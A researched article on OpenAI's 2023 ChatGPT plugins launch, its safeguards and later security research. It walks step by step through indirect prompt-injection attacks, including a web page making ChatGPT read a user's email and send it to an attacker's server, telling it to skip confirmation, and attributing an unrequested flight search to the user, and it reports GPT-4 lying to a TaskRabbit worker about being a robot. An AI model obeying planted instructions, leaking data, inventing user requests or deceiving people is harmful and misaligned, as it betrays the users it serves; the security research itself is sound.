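# OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins Launch of March 2023 and Its Safety Section

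## What OpenAI released and the safeguards it described

ChatGPT plugins were tools that OpenAI's chatbot could call during a conversation to read the live web, run a program or use another company's service. OpenAI announced them on March 23, 2023, in a post that introduced the product and discussed its risks. It has since withdrawn them. In its help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, OpenAI now uses "plugin" for a different product, a bundle of written instructions and connected apps.

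Before that day ChatGPT could only write. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word, which OpenAI then trained further on human ratings of its answers. Its knowledge extended only as far as that text. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page for users, warned that the chatbot had no internet connection and knew little about events after 2021. TechCrunch put the cutoff at around September 2021. If a user asked about last night's game, ChatGPT might politely decline to answer, or it might invent a score. Such an invention is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model it released that same month, defines as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". ChatGPT also could not act on what it wrote. For example, it could explain how to book a table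 but could not make the booking.

### The new tools

Twelve companies built the first third-party plugins, including Expedia and KAYAK for travel, Instacart for groceries, Wolfram for mathematics, and Slack. TechCrunch reported that the OpenTable plugin searched restaurants for available tables and that the Instacart plugin placed orders with local stores. Zapier's plugin had the widest reach because Zapier connects to other applications, including Gmail and Google Sheets, and can trigger tasks in them.

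OpenAI ran two more plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter that let the model write and run Python programs. It also published the source code of a retrieval plugin, which developers could install to let ChatGPT search a private collection of files, notes or emails.

In the announcement, OpenAI compared plugins to "eyes and ears" for a language model. The comparison leaves out that plugins can also act, for example by ordering groceries. OpenAI said they could perform "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request, and described them as tools with safety as a core principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "Plugins are very experimental still".

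### One request, step by step

An outside company ran its software on its own server and offered an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses to which other programs can send requests in a fixed format. To make a plugin, the company wrote two files. The API specification lists the addresses, or endpoints, and describes what each one does and what data it takes. The manifest describes the plugin as a whole, once for users and once for the model.

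OpenAI published a sample manifest of about a dozen lines for a plugin that keeps a to-do list. Users see the name "TODO Manager" and the description "Manages your TODOs!". The model gets the name "todo_manager" and the description "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The remaining lines give the location of the API specification, a logo, a legal page and a contact address, and specify that the plugin needs no login. Plugins that work with a user's private account do need a login, often through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password.

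Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to put "buy milk" on the list. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, set out the sequence from OpenAI's developer documentation. Applied to the to-do plugin, it runs like this:

1. The user enables the plugin.
2. OpenAI puts the manifest's description for the model, along with the plugin's endpoints, into the model's context, meaning the text from which the model composes its replies.
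3. The user types the request, and the model judges from the description whether the plugin is relevant to it.
4. The model picks an endpoint, presumably one for adding items, and fills in the data that the specification asks for. ChatGPT sends the request to the developer's server.
5. The server adds the item and returns a response, which enters the context too.
6. The model interprets the response and writes an answer for the user.

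ChatGPT decides when to call the to-do list based on how it interprets a few sentences of ordinary English, rather than a rule written by a programmer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats* (2023) quotes OpenAI's description of the model as an "intelligent API caller". In OpenAI's example, a user asks where to stay in Paris, and the model may decide to call a hotel plugin and use the results in its answer.

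Outsiders write some of those sentences. The developer's description enters the context at step 2, before the user has typed anything, and the server's response enters at step 5. Users do not normally see the description, which OpenAI inserted in a message "invisible to end users", according to OpenAI documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*

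Developers decided how far the two descriptions differed. In the KAYAK manifest that Iqbal and colleagues reproduce, they are nearly the same sentence about flights, stays and rental cars. *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023) describes a plugin that the programmer Simon Willison built the day after the launch to let ChatGPT query an online database. Its description for users was one short line about running queries, while its description for the model was a paragraph of instructions on which commands to use and which to avoid. Willison repeated one prohibition with growing exasperation because the model kept trying the forbidden command.

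The plugin worked when Willison asked for the most popular add-ons to his software. ChatGPT wrote a database query that sorted them by their number of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the server returned five records, and ChatGPT presented them as a numbered list. The screen showed the plugin's name with the label "UNVERIFIED". Users could click a small arrow to see the query and the returned data, but only after ChatGPT had made the call.

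Willison's instructions were harmless, but they show that the model can take commands from any text it receives, including the user's request, the developer's description and the server's response. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text arrives in a web page, a file or a tool's response. Security researchers were soon trying it on live plugins.

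ChatGPT also sends information to plugins. The model determines what each request contains, and Iqbal and colleagues note that it might add details the user never typed, such as their country and state.

### Why tools might help, and why they might hurt

The announcement's safety section begins with the benefits of plugins. OpenAI argued that a model that can look up information is less likely to make up answers, and that it can cite references so users can check its answers. OpenAI hoped this would reduce overreliance, its term for users trusting a model so much that they miss its mistakes.

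That is plausible, but a model can still hallucinate after looking something up. In the system card, OpenAI distinguishes open-domain hallucinations, where the model confidently states something false about the world, from closed-domain ones, where it adds things that are not in the text it was given. Plugins help mainly with the open-domain kind. Willison encountered the closed-domain kind within a day, when ChatGPT more than once looked up the answer in the database and then invented one anyway. He suspected that ChatGPT was cutting long results short to fit a length limit and inventing the rest, and he called this "an extremely serious problem" for a tool designed solely to query a database.

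References can also mislead users. TechCrunch recalled that WebGPT, OpenAI's experimental browsing system from 2021, sometimes quoted unreliable sources and had an incentive to pick material from sites that users would find convincing. A citation protects readers who check it, but it may simply make the answer look better to those who don't. OpenAI had described a related effect in the system card, writing that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people learn to trust it.

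OpenAI warned that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions, and might make people who set out to defraud, mislead or abuse others more capable. Plugins would also carry the model into new domains, where its "mistaken or misaligned actions" could do new kinds of damage. (A misaligned action is one that departs from what the people responsible for the system intend.) This last risk can arise even when nobody intends harm. If ChatGPT misunderstands a question about flights while it has access to a booking service, the user may end up with the wrong ticket instead of just a wrong answer.

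OpenAI said these concerns had guided the design "from day one". It had also done red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, and cited the findings as a reason for both its safeguards and a gradual release. OpenAI ended the section with a broader concern about work. It cited its own recent working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them.

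### The browser

The browsing plugin could send only GET requests, the type a web browser normally sends to fetch a page. Submitting a form or changing data on a site usually takes another type, most often a POST request, so the plugin could read pages but not submit forms. OpenAI explained that "transactional" operations such as form submission offer more openings for security and safety problems. It said the limit "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain classes of risk.

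The idea came from WebGPT, a system OpenAI described in a 2021 paper. *WebGPT* explains that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human had demonstrated this, the model might stumble on it, and reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful outputs, would probably strengthen the habit. OpenAI's researchers therefore allowed the model only to send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing links. They rated the remaining risk as very low, partly because the model seemed far too weak to find a way around the restriction.

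They did not expect that reassurance to last, and wrote that "the burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access should increase as the models improve. In March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model with web access to the public, under much the same restriction. The announcement gives sensible reasons for the design but no measurements of how well it worked.

A GET-only rule also leaves a way to send data out, because the address in a GET request can contain data. The plugin Willison built used only GET requests, each with a complete database query in its address. The rule doesn't restrict what a fetched page contains, either.

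The browsing plugin relied on Microsoft's Bing to find pages. OpenAI said this meant it inherited Microsoft's work on the reliability of sources, as well as a "safe-mode" that filters out problematic content. TechCrunch was more wary, since people can game search rankings and the live web gets less filtering than a fixed set of training data. The plugin also ran in an isolated service, which mostly protects OpenAI by keeping ChatGPT's browsing apart from the rest of its infrastructure.

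Several other measures benefited websites. The browser identified itself as "ChatGPT-User" and obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a site automated visitors should not access. When a site blocked access, the user might see the message "click failed". OpenAI published the browser's IP addresses, limited how often it sent requests, and promised to use it only to act on users' requests, not to collect pages automatically.

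Finally, the browser displayed the sites it had visited and cited them in its answers. OpenAI said this would let users verify the answers and give publishers credit. The Decoder observed, however, that readers who already have the answer in the chat window have little reason to click through to the publishers' sites. OpenAI let sites opt out but offered no other remedy and asked for suggestions.

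### Code, private documents and other companies' plugins

The danger with the code interpreter was that the model might write a program that did something nobody wanted. OpenAI therefore ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to anything outside it. Each conversation got its own session, with temporary disk space and a time limit, and users could upload files and download the results. OpenAI capped the resources a session could use and blocked the code from accessing the internet. It conceded that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The sandbox is the easiest safeguard in the announcement to assess because it does not depend on how the model behaves. As long as the sandbox works, a badly written program can do little damage outside its own session.

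The retrieval plugin turns documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a search can find passages close in meaning to a question. The best matches are then added to the conversation. OpenAI reasoned that a tool which only searches has no external effects, so the main risk was privacy and authorisation. It made developers responsible for that risk, telling them to add only content they had permission to use and to share in users' chats. But the documents might include emails, which anyone can send, so a retrieval plugin could put a stranger's words into the model's context. OpenAI did not mention this possibility in its short account of the risks.

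The announcement gives the least detail on safeguards for third-party plugins. It discusses safety or security considerations for the browser, the code interpreter and retrieval, but for other companies' plugins it provides the sample manifest and instructions for building one. The nearest thing to a safety argument comes at the end of the passage on the code interpreter, where OpenAI calls plugins a "safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world" without elaborating. The reasoning seems to be that code with open internet access could do almost anything, whereas a plugin offers a short list of operations that its developer has defined in advance, and the user has to switch it on first. How much safety this provides depends on the operations, since sending an email through Zapier can do more harm than adding an item to a to-do list.

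The developer documentation was more concrete. By the summer of 2023, when Iqbal and colleagues examined it, OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store and said it would remove any that later changed. It required encrypted connections, restricted each plugin's communication to its own root domain, and required authentication for plugins that acted on a user's behalf. Unlike the browser, third-party plugins could send POST requests. For these and any other requests that might alter a user's data, OpenAI required the plugin's developer to build in a step where the user confirms. Iqbal and colleagues called the rules a step in the right direction but judged them insufficient.

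### The rollout as planned

OpenAI presented the release as iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from their use before widening access. It planned to start with a small number of developers and paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers from a waitlist, then extend access "as we learn more". After this alpha phase, developers would also be able to use plugins in their own products built on OpenAI's models. The Decoder reported that the rollout was slow because of the new security risks.

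OpenAI set out an order for expanding access but no criteria for moving from one stage to the next. It did not say how many people "a small number" was, what it would need to observe before letting in more, or what finding would make it stop. Outsiders could therefore see access widen but could not tell whether OpenAI had first learned from the earlier users.

OpenAI directed outside researchers who wanted to study the risks of plugins, or ways to reduce them, to its Researcher Access Program. It also invited researchers and developers to submit evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's abilities and safety, through Evals, a testing framework whose code it had recently made public.

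## Red-team findings and the outside reaction

Before the launch, OpenAI tested plugins with its own staff and outside collaborators. It reported the results in one sentence of its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). The testers found that plugins, "if released without safeguards", could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send spam and fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, and misuse the information ChatGPT sent them.

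OpenAI gave no examples, so these are invented. Suppose a recipe plugin returns a soup recipe with an added instruction under the ingredients to recommend one brand of saucepan. If the model follows it, the prompt injection has worked. As an example of the email finding, a swindler could have ChatGPT write a fake bank notice and send it through an email plugin to a few thousand addresses. Without the plugin, the swindler would have to find another way to send it.

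OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A plugin might get around a refusal by supplying the forbidden instructions from its own server, so that ChatGPT only has to pass them on. Plugin owners could also misuse personal information. A holiday plugin, for example, needs information about where users live and when they will be away, which its owner could sell to advertisers or burglars.

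The findings describe the risks of plugins "if released without safeguards," which limits what anyone can conclude from them. OpenAI did not say how many people tested the product, how often their attacks succeeded, or whether any still worked once the safeguards were in place. It also published no before-and-after comparison for plugins, as it had for GPT-4 earlier that month. The GPT-4 system card showed answers from an early version with few protections alongside answers from the launched version, so readers could see some of what had changed.

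OpenAI said it was using the findings to restrict risky behaviour and to make it clearer to users when a plugin was running. It did not say which safeguards addressed which findings, and some safeguards address them poorly. Asking the user to confirm an email protects someone whose assistant is about to send it by mistake, but it does not stop a user who intends to send spam. ChatGPT's settings also cannot retract a customer's travel dates once a travel company has them.

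### Earlier evidence about tools

The GPT-4 system card has a short section on what the model could do with other software. One tester connected an early version of GPT-4 to several tools, including ones that searched scientific papers and checked a chemical supplier's catalogue. The tester used them to find chemicals on sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI chose a harmless example but warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. It added that buying a chemical still involved some friction.

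*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article of April 14, names a chemist who did work of this kind, Andrew White of the University of Rochester. White used what the article calls "plug-ins" to give GPT-4 access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers. These were not the product OpenAI announced in March. GPT-4 testing began in 2022, and the system card describes a tester who added the tools to the model. The chemistry test is good evidence that tools can make a model more dangerous, but it can't show whether the safeguards on ChatGPT plugins would have prevented any misuse.

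The system card also covers tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that put GPT-4 in a loop where it could run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. But the researchers found GPT-4 ineffective at the larger task of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding being shut down. They did not have the final version of the model, which had improvements relevant to some of these weaknesses.

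Researchers had already written about prompt injection when plugins launched. A month earlier, in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that connecting a model to outside sources blurs the line between data and instructions, so having it process an attacker's web page is much like running the attacker's program.

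In a later revision, they demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot, which by then ran on GPT-4. The chatbot could read whatever page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and text invisible to the user could still steer it. They noted that an attacker could target OpenAI's retrieval plugin in a similar way by planting instructions in the files it searched. A short planted instruction could also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which would make the attack harder to spot.

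OpenAI listed prompt injection as one of four findings, but it can also cause the other three. Greshake and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a message containing instructions and then sends those instructions on to other people, like a computer worm. The assistant is then sending spam that the account's owner never asked for. An email could also contain instructions to look up private data and send it out.

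They showed that such attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeeded. Still, they wrote that effective defences were lacking, and OpenAI did not claim to have found one. The safeguards in its announcement limited what some tools could do, but none gave the model a reliable way to distinguish a user's instructions from someone else's.

### The people who tested GPT-4

OpenAI did not name the outsiders who tested plugins. Much more is known about the red team that tested the GPT-4 model. The announcement did not specify which model plugins ran on, and people at the time were confused about their connection to GPT-4. Some press coverage described plugins as a GPT-4 feature, while a Twitter user insisted that they ran only on the older GPT-3.5.

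Murgia spoke to more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people on the GPT-4 red team, among them academics, lawyers, teachers and security researchers. Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. In total, the team spent roughly 500 to 2,000 hours testing. A thousand ChatGPT users would together reach the upper figure in two hours.

Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Murgia that OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who looked at cyberattacks on military systems, was at first surprised by how detailed the model's instructions were, but she and other security testers found its answers considerably safer by the end. This praise mostly concerns what GPT-4 wrote.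 The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks the testers by name and notes that their participation "is not an endorsement" of OpenAI's deployment plans.

The testers were more worried about plugins. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that GPT-4 was "frozen", meaning it no longer learned and had no memory. He thought internet access could make it "a very powerful system connected to the world". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, feared that plugins would lead to a world with humans "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online, get into a bank account or send the police to someone's house, and wanted much more robust testing first.

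The plugins of March 2023 fell well short of that. Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer* describes a test of the Instacart plugin in which ChatGPT put together a shopping list and linked to a filled basket, leaving the user to place the order. But Hendrycks was asking where the product was heading, and the grocery test offers little reassurance about that. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it took safety seriously and had tested plugins before launch.

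Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals. She argued that testing had to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". This partly supports OpenAI's gradual rollout, which rested on the same idea. But Frase also wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the reporting systems for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. OpenAI had not promised to publish what it learned from early users.

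Another GPT-4 tester, Aviv Ovadya, thought red-teaming was too narrow. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* summarises his proposal for "violet teaming", in which experts on schools, journalism or the military would get a model before its release and use it to build defences for their own institutions. Platformer also asked OpenAI about the fear that plugins would create unpredictable new harms, but the company did not respond.

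### Fifty thousand actions

On March 24, the day after the announcement, the AI safety researcher who posts as davidad (2023) compared two of OpenAI's decisions in a Twitter post. OpenAI had cut its code sandbox off from the internet so that programs written by the model would have no direct effects in the world. It had also partnered with Zapier to let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

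OpenAI argued that plugins perform only constrained actions at the user's explicit request. Code with open internet access has no such limits, so the argument partly explains how OpenAI could consistently block it while allowing plugins.

But a constrained action, such as sending an email, is not always safe, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have checked 50,000 actions individually. One person who replied to davidad suggested that some of these actions might come close to running code, and gave a 40 percent chance that somebody would set up a way to use them like that within a couple of weeks.

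OpenAI's other condition, the explicit request, is even weaker, and davidad's complaint is valid here. The condition depends on the model distinguishing the user's words from other text, which indirect prompt injection can prevent. If the model mistakes an attacker's sentence in a web page for the user's request, it may report that the user wanted an action the user has never heard of.

The sandbox caused some confusion. In a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished, Parmy Olson quotes Marco Cardoso, a Microsoft engineer who had tested ChatGPT's coding abilities and found that it could "make requests to any server on the Internet". That contradicts OpenAI's description of the code interpreter, but Cardoso had added his own instruction limiting the tool to one domain, so he may have been using his own setup rather than OpenAI's sandbox.

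Risk probably depends on the kind of action rather than the number of actions. In *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, an August 2023 essay about AI tools in general, Schneier and Sanders (2023) sort tools by what they do. Looking things up, making calculations and reading sensors carry modest risk, while sending messages to other people or controlling physical objects such as locks carries much more. They add that combining the two kinds makes each riskier.

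By that standard, Wolfram's mathematics plugin was fairly tame, but Zapier's connection to Gmail was not. According to Stratechery, ChatGPT users could have three plugins active at once, so they could also create their own combinations. A tool that searches private documents and a tool that sends email are each useful, but someone who turns on both gives the model what it needs to email the documents to a stranger.

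### Could developers already do this?

Another reply to davidad asked what plugins made possible that the API had not. Developers could already pay to call OpenAI's models from their own programs, and a few lines of Python could pass the model's output to another service and feed the result back. The chemistry tester had built something similar months earlier. If GPT-4 was dangerous with tools, that danger may have existed before plugins.

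Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, took the objection seriously but offered four ways plugins might still add risk. They made tools available to people who could not program, and who might trust the tools more because they came as part of ChatGPT. They made connections to the model easier and more rewarding to build, so there would be many more of them. They could get everyone into bad habits, and Mowshowitz was uneasy about how readily people were handing over their information and permissions to AI products. Finally, OpenAI might be training the model to use plugins, which would work better than explaining each tool in a prompt.

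The first two are hard to dispute. Willison had a working plugin the day after the launch. The risk also falls on different people, because a programmer who connects GPT-4 to an email account has at least seen the parts and chosen to combine them, while a subscriber who clicks on a plugin is relying on OpenAI and on another company whose code they haven't read.

Mowshowitz at first assumed that OpenAI simply described the plugins to the model in its prompt, rather than training the model to use them. He changed his mind after reading *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023). Stephen Wolfram, whose company made one of the first plugins, wrote that the final part of ChatGPT's training had taught it when to consult an outside source, including "when to reach out to the Wolfram plugin".

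According to the same post, training was not enough. Wolfram's team also had to write a prompt, an experience they compared to animal wrangling. They used capital letters to insist on one style of naming variables, and ChatGPT still sometimes used another. When Wolfram entered a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but did not call the plugin until told to "Use Wolfram". Overlooking a useful tool is merely annoying, but a company that can't reliably get ChatGPT to follow its plugin's rule about variable names should not expect much from a rule about when to send an email.

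OpenAI soon gave API developers models with similar training. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings new features to the API of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5* reported that new versions, dated June 13, could recognise when a request called for an outside function, much as ChatGPT did with plugins. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this mattered because people had already tried to use the models as agents, but the models often made basic mistakes, such as inventing tools they did not have. So by the summer, the objection that everything was possible through the API, already true in principle in March, had become much truer in practice.

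With that release, OpenAI also acknowledged that text from an untrusted tool could make a model take unintended actions. It advised developers to use trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation.

Mowshowitz doubted that plugins fundamentally changed what a determined developer could do, but he thought their practical effect would be huge. That seems right, and it makes the safeguards more important, since most of the new users could not build their own.

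### Enthusiasm and alarm

Much of the early reaction was enthusiastic. Stratechery reported that ChatGPT with Wolfram's plugin quickly and correctly answered three questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. When it asked for Tesla's share price and revenue, the share price was right, but the revenue figure came from out-of-date data. Willison thought plugins could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups".

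Stratechery also called the whole thing "rather scary". It took some hope from the neuroscience writer and inventor Jeff Hawkins, who argues that intelligence is like a map, which a general can use to plan an attack and a merchant can use to plan a trade route, but which has no goals of its own. Even if Hawkins is right, this is limited comfort, because people with bad intentions can use a model with no goals of its own to cause all four of the problems OpenAI's red team found.

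Readers of LessWrong, many of whom worry about AI causing a catastrophe, were often appalled. They had debated for years whether people could safely keep an advanced AI in a "box", cut off from the world, and OpenAI was now connecting one to email and shopping within months of releasing it. One reader feared that businesses would come to depend on these connections too heavily to switch them off. The same reader thought that after a few more generations of the model, the right combination of plugins might produce an agent capable of causing a catastrophe.

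Commenters there drew different lessons. One preferred that these systems fail publicly while the stakes were low, so that people would learn how hard they are to control, which is close to OpenAI's own case for gradual release. Another doubted that the public would learn much from steady privacy breaches and petty attacks, because people are already used to them. They disagreed about whether early failures would be conspicuous enough to change anyone's behaviour, and in March 2023 neither side had much evidence.

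The week after the launch, more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Platformer supported the pause, partly because governments needed time to decide questions such as how much internet access models should have. Olson thought the letter exaggerated what chatbots could do and distracted from nearer risks, including the rush to plug ChatGPT into companies' systems. She wrote that OpenAI's testers could have covered only a fraction of the ways that millions of people might misuse GPT-4, and that the gaps mattered more once it could act. A pause in training would not have addressed these risks, since the companies were connecting a model that already existed.

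## Attacks and flaws found in live plugins

Within two months of the launch, researchers were using live plugins to do some of what OpenAI's red team had warned about. In May 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, built a web page that made ChatGPT read an email and send a summary to a server he chose. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working proof of concept he had seen for using prompt injection to steal private data through plugins.

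### How the email got out

The attack used two plugins from outside companies. WebPilot fetched web pages and summarised them. Zapier's plugin could read a user's Gmail once the user had given permission through OAuth. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the sequence:

1. The attacker puts instructions for ChatGPT in the text of a web page.
2. A user who has both plugins switched on asks ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT calls WebPilot.
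3. WebPilot returns the text, including the instructions, and ChatGPT follows them as if they came from the user.
4. ChatGPT calls Zapier and gets the user's latest email.
5. ChatGPT summarises the email in a few words and adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to fetch that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

The last step works because a web address can carry data. If an address on the attacker's server ends in "dentist moved to Tuesday", the server can record those words even if no page exists there.

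OpenAI had limited its own browser to GET requests, but that limit did not apply to WebPilot or Zapier. It would not have helped much here anyway, because both of WebPilot's fetches were ordinary page requests. OpenAI's rule that a plugin could communicate only with its own root domain would not have helped much either, because ChatGPT needed to contact only WebPilot's server. WebPilot, which was designed to fetch pages from anywhere on the web, then contacted the attacker's server.

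Rehberger named this kind of attack cross-plugin request forgery. In it, content read through one plugin makes ChatGPT use another without the user asking. The name comes from cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another system, such as the visitor's home router. Security researchers call the browser a "confused deputy" because it has authority that the attacker lacks and misuses it on the attacker's behalf. In Rehberger's attack, the confused deputy was ChatGPT, which sent Zapier a request backed by permission the user had given. Zapier had no obvious way to detect that a web page had prompted the request.

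Anyone who can add text to the page, perhaps by leaving a comment, can try the same attack without owning the page. ChatGPT sometimes asked the user for confirmation before going ahead, so Rehberger included an instruction not to ask. A model's own requests for confirmation are therefore a weak safeguard, because an attacker can tell it to stop making them.

Zapier responded promptly by requiring a confirmation that only the logged-in user could give. A simple link in the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it.

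Rehberger had already found a simpler leak in April. If ChatGPT's answer contained the address of an image, the chat window loaded the image automatically. Instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT summarise the conversation and put the summary in the address of an image on the attacker's server. Loading the image would then send the summary to the attacker. The attack needed only one plugin, to read the page. In Rehberger's demonstration, the stolen text included a made-up secret from earlier in the chat.

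Rehberger reported the problem on April 9, 2023. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* later reported a first fix, which made ChatGPT check an image's address before showing it, but only in the web version. By then he was demonstrating the leak with a GPT, a type of custom chatbot that OpenAI introduced in November 2023, so the fix took at least seven months.

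### A flight to Hawaii

In *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a Tom's Hardware journalist repeated one of Rehberger's milder experiments. He copied one of the site's articles, added an instruction at the end to search for flights from Seattle to Hawaii, and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly through WebPilot. It then told him that he had mentioned wanting to fly to Hawaii, opened the Expedia plugin without asking, and recommended three flights.

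OpenAI had said that plugins would act at a user's "explicit request", but ChatGPT attributed to the journalist a request he had never made in the chat. It did not book anything, and he would still have had to click a link and buy a ticket.

An injection can also do damage without a second plugin. In another test, the journalist added invisible praise to a CV with a tool built by Kai Greshake, one of the researchers who had described indirect prompt injection in February. ChatGPT read the CV through the AskYourPDF plugin and concluded that the candidate seemed "like a strong hire".

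These tests prove that the attacks were possible but don't measure how often they succeed. The Expedia test also shows that someone other than Rehberger could make one work. Tom's Hardware cautioned that prompt injections don't always work and gave its impression, without measuring, that ChatGPT might follow them half the time or less. It added that even a 10 percent success rate would be enough for a thief who could try the attack on many people. The tests were demonstrations on willing accounts, so they don't show whether any thief was trying such attacks.

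### Chat with Code

After the email attack, OpenAI announced that it would reject plugins from its store if they did not require the user's confirmation before taking an action. Rehberger was pleased and felt "slightly responsible", but soon doubted that anyone was enforcing the rule.

To look for risky plugins, he downloaded the details of all 445 then in the store and picked out the 51 (about 11 percent) that used OAuth, since those could probably act on a user's account elsewhere. He tried a few and found more that were vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery. His main example in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* was Chat with Code, which let ChatGPT work on a user's GitHub projects. A web page read through WebPilot could get the plugin to make all of the user's private projects public.

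Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over several months and received little or no feedback. He also wrote to plugin developers, but some never answered, and some of the contact links in their manifests did not work. He argued that OpenAI should fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, so that hundreds of developers would not each have to solve it. In its June warning about untrusted tools, OpenAI mentioned "a proof-of-concept exploit", according to *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*. Rehberger suspected that this referred to his work, which OpenAI did not credit.

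According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, someone then posted a conversation on Reddit in which ChatGPT had unexpectedly created an issue (a note about a bug or task) on GitHub. The user had enabled Chat with Code and Link Reader, a plugin that read web pages. It appeared to be an accident, with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, and within hours OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation.

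An unwanted GitHub issue is a small harm, but it is the sort of "unintended action" that OpenAI had warned about in March. The plugin's removal shows that OpenAI could enforce its rule quickly. However, OpenAI had let the plugin into the store, and kept it there even after Rehberger published a demonstration of it exposing private code.

The rule also didn't cover the email attack. The developer documentation required confirmation for requests that might alter a user's data, but in this attack Zapier only read an email and WebPilot only fetched a page. Rehberger pointed out that plugins differ from browsers in this respect, because request forgery in a browser mainly threatens actions that change something. ChatGPT could read private data for an attacker and then send it out, so a plugin that only reads needs protection too.

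OpenAI later added some protection in ChatGPT itself. In 2024, Rehberger reported in Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* that his older demonstrations no longer worked with the browsing tool. After minor changes to the wording, he got web pages to trigger other tools again.

### What 268 plugins could do

Rehberger picked plugins that looked dangerous, so his results can't show how common the risks were. Iqbal and colleagues looked at the whole store, which listed 268 plugins on June 6, 2023. They began with a list of ways plugins, users and ChatGPT might attack one another, drawn partly from older research on phone apps, websites and smart-home devices. They downloaded each plugin's manifest, API specification and privacy policy, and noted what it did, what data it collected and whether it needed access to an account. If a plugin looked capable of one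 of the attacks, they installed it and tested the worrying feature. They revised the list of attacks as they went, added a few newer plugins to the study, and finished at the end of July.

| What a plugin had the potential to do | Plugins | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect too much of a user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received users' conversations, including login details |
| Take over a user's account elsewhere | 27 | Two developers offered identical plugins called Upskillr |
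| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use it for every travel question |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Jio received requests from users who had asked for Tira |
| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT reply only in English |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 | ChatSSHPlug asked for the password or private key to a user's server |

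The 27 plugins that could take over accounts are about a tenth of the store, and the 35 that could harvest data are about an eighth. These figures count risky capabilities rather than attacks. Iqbal and colleagues mounted no attacks, and stressed that a risky feature might come from a bug, careless design or the limits of the plugin system rather than malice. Some of the risk is also hard to separate from a plugin's purpose, since a tool that manages your server needs access to it, and a tool that turns a conversation into a PDF has to receive the conversation.

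According to its privacy policy, PDF Exporter did not collect, store or share personal information. When the researchers tried the plugin on a conversation that contained login details, ChatGPT sent it those details along with everything else. They found nothing in the plugin's specification to filter them out. Neither the user nor OpenAI could see whether the developer then kept the details.

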